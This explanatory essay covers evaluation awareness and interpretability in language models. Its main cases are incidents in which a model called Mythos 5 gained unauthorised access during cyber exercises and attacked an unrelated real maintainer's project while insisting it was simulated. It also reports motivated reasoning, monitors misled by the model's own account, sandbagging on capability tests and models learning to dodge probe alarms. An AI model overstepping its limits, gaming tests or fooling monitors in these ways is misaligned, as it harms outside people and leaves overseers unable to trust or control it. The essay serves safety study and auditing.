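Probes can detect when a model recognises a test without saying so. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* reports that all six open-weight models in its study distinguished tests from real use internally, in at least some layers. Several groups, including Anthropic, have steered models by strengthening or removing the activations associated with being tested. According to Li and colleagues, this changed behaviour relevant to safety, so the recognition was affecting what those models did.

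A model that behaves better when it recognises a test isn't necessarily scheming. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that Anthropic's researchers concluded Claude Sonnet 4.5's better behaviour under observation wasn't malicious, and that they compared it with the way people behave better when they think someone cares. But even harmless recognition makes a test score a poor guide to a model's behaviour elsewhere.

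A model can also make the opposite mistake and treat a real situation as a simulation. In September 2026 Anthropic published an analysis of four incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to it. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 took harmful actions while repeatedly writing that everything around it was simulated.

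Anthropic used a tool that translates activations into paragraphs of ordinary language. At 234 of its actions, the model explicitly described the environment as simulated in its reasoning. At 44 of these (19%), the translation suggested the environment was real. A second tool found signs of words such as "probably" and "perhaps" at 11.6% of positions in sentences that described the environment as simulated, compared with 8.2% in similar text. The model may have had doubts it did not write down.

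Anthropic regards this evidence as weak, because the translations can be invented. The 19% is also hard to interpret without knowing how often the tool produces the same suggestion when an environment really is simulated. Some translations described the model as "building a justification for continuing", but that could just describe the argument it was writing.

A behavioural experiment gave clearer evidence. Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the results of each action, one at a time and without the earlier history. The copies judged 79% of these results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model's reasoning had clearly made that judgement for only 1% of its actions. The model could therefore read the evidence correctly but failed to do so during its task.

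Anthropic's first report on the incidents relied on the models' own statements and treated the incidents as closer to operational failures. Anthropic later wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed. Some of its automated monitors also relied on the model's own account. They read the model's reasoning after the event and would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because that reasoning led them to conclude that the environment was simulated.

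### How far a replayed test can explain an action

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, had a similar incident in July 2026. Mythos 5 acted against people or organisations outside a cybersecurity exercise in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst run, it attacked a software project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the exercise, and wrote that the maintainer was simulated. No real-world harm resulted, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). The institute wanted to know whether the model's mistaken statement about the maintainer explained the attack.

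In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the run with altered information. During a long task, a model periodically summarises its work so far and continues from the summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 facts indicating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the exercise. They then let the model continue for up to 50 turns while a simulator responded to its actions. In separate runs, they asked it whether the attack would harm a real person and whether it was within the scope of the exercise.

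With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. But when it continued the task, it attacked in every sample, even with all 16 additions. A further section telling it not to attack stopped it in 22 of 25 samples. With so few samples, the true rate of continued attacks could plausibly be from about 3% to 31%.

The replays are good evidence that the model did not attack merely because it lacked information about the maintainer. They cannot show what the model believed while attacking, because its answers came from separate runs. The results also depended on how the question was worded. Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in situations where they answered that doing so would harm real people. When the models were asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three showed a clear gap between their answers and actions.

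The reasons Mythos 5 gave add to the evidence. One was that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained instructions for an AI coding assistant, but people who use such assistants also keep such files. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, and every one they found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. They call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training had favoured completing tasks, but they could not test that explanation without details of the training.

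Replays of Anthropic's own incident suggest that where information appears affects what the model does. A reminder about the limits of the task stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of replays when it came just before the next action, but in 40% when it came three turns earlier. A single unambiguous line saying that a system was on the public internet always stopped the original plan, though in 22% of those replays the model looked for a simulated way to carry it out. AISI's additions may have had so little effect because they were in a summary, where later activity could outweigh them.

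A replay is also a simulation, and some models recognise it as one. AISI ran eight models through 100 new simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 attempted a full attack on an outside target in 60% of runs, and its reasoning raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2%. When the researchers asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, 45% of its answers identified an alignment test as the purpose. Three later Claude models attempted an attack in at most 1% of runs, but they were much more likely to suspect a test, so their better results may not reflect better behaviour in real use. GPT-6 Astra attempted an attack in 32% of runs, and stated in 89% that the responses to its actions were fabricated.

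Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model has written that it is in a simulation. The July incident supports this, because Mythos 5 wrote the same thing about a real person. Good behaviour from a model that suspects a test is harder to interpret, and more replays of the same kind will not make it clearer.

### The case against relying on interpretability, and the reply

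The results so far give sceptics of interpretability a strong argument. In AuditBench, the best black-box tools beat every tool that used internals. Anthropic had full access to Mythos 5, but its audit before release gave no warning of misbehaviour this severe. The company still trusts a model's written reasoning and answers more than readings of its activations. Interpretability also has its own oracle problem, because a person or another model decides what a feature means and there is usually no independent way to check the label. If the tools find nothing suspicious, the model may be safe, or the tools may have missed the relevant activations.

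Defenders of white-box tools can reply that AuditBench favoured black-box ones. Its training discouraged models from confessing but left the behaviour itself in place, so a persistent questioner could often provoke it. Questioning is less useful against a model that deliberately does badly on tests of its abilities. Sheshadri and colleagues report that black-box access was not enough for auditors to identify such models in a 2025 study by Jordan Taylor and colleagues. This shows that better questions are not always a substitute for white-box tools, though it doesn't prove that those tools would have succeeded.

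Evaluators can also use a model's internals to improve a behavioural test. If they can weaken the activations associated with being tested, they can rerun the test and see whether the model behaves worse. They need a control, because steering the activations can itself cause faults, such as the false confessions in AuditBench. One possible control is to make random changes of the same size. If only the targeted change makes the model behave worse, the model's recognition of the test was probably improving the original result.

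Training may still make these tools unreliable. If developers rewarded a model whenever a probe raised no alarm, the model might learn to avoid the alarm without losing the bad behaviour, much as coding models have learned to pass tests without solving the problem. Developers can reduce this risk by keeping some probes out of training and using them only for audits. Even then, if they retrain the model after each alarm until the alarms stop, they are selecting for a model that those probes cannot catch.
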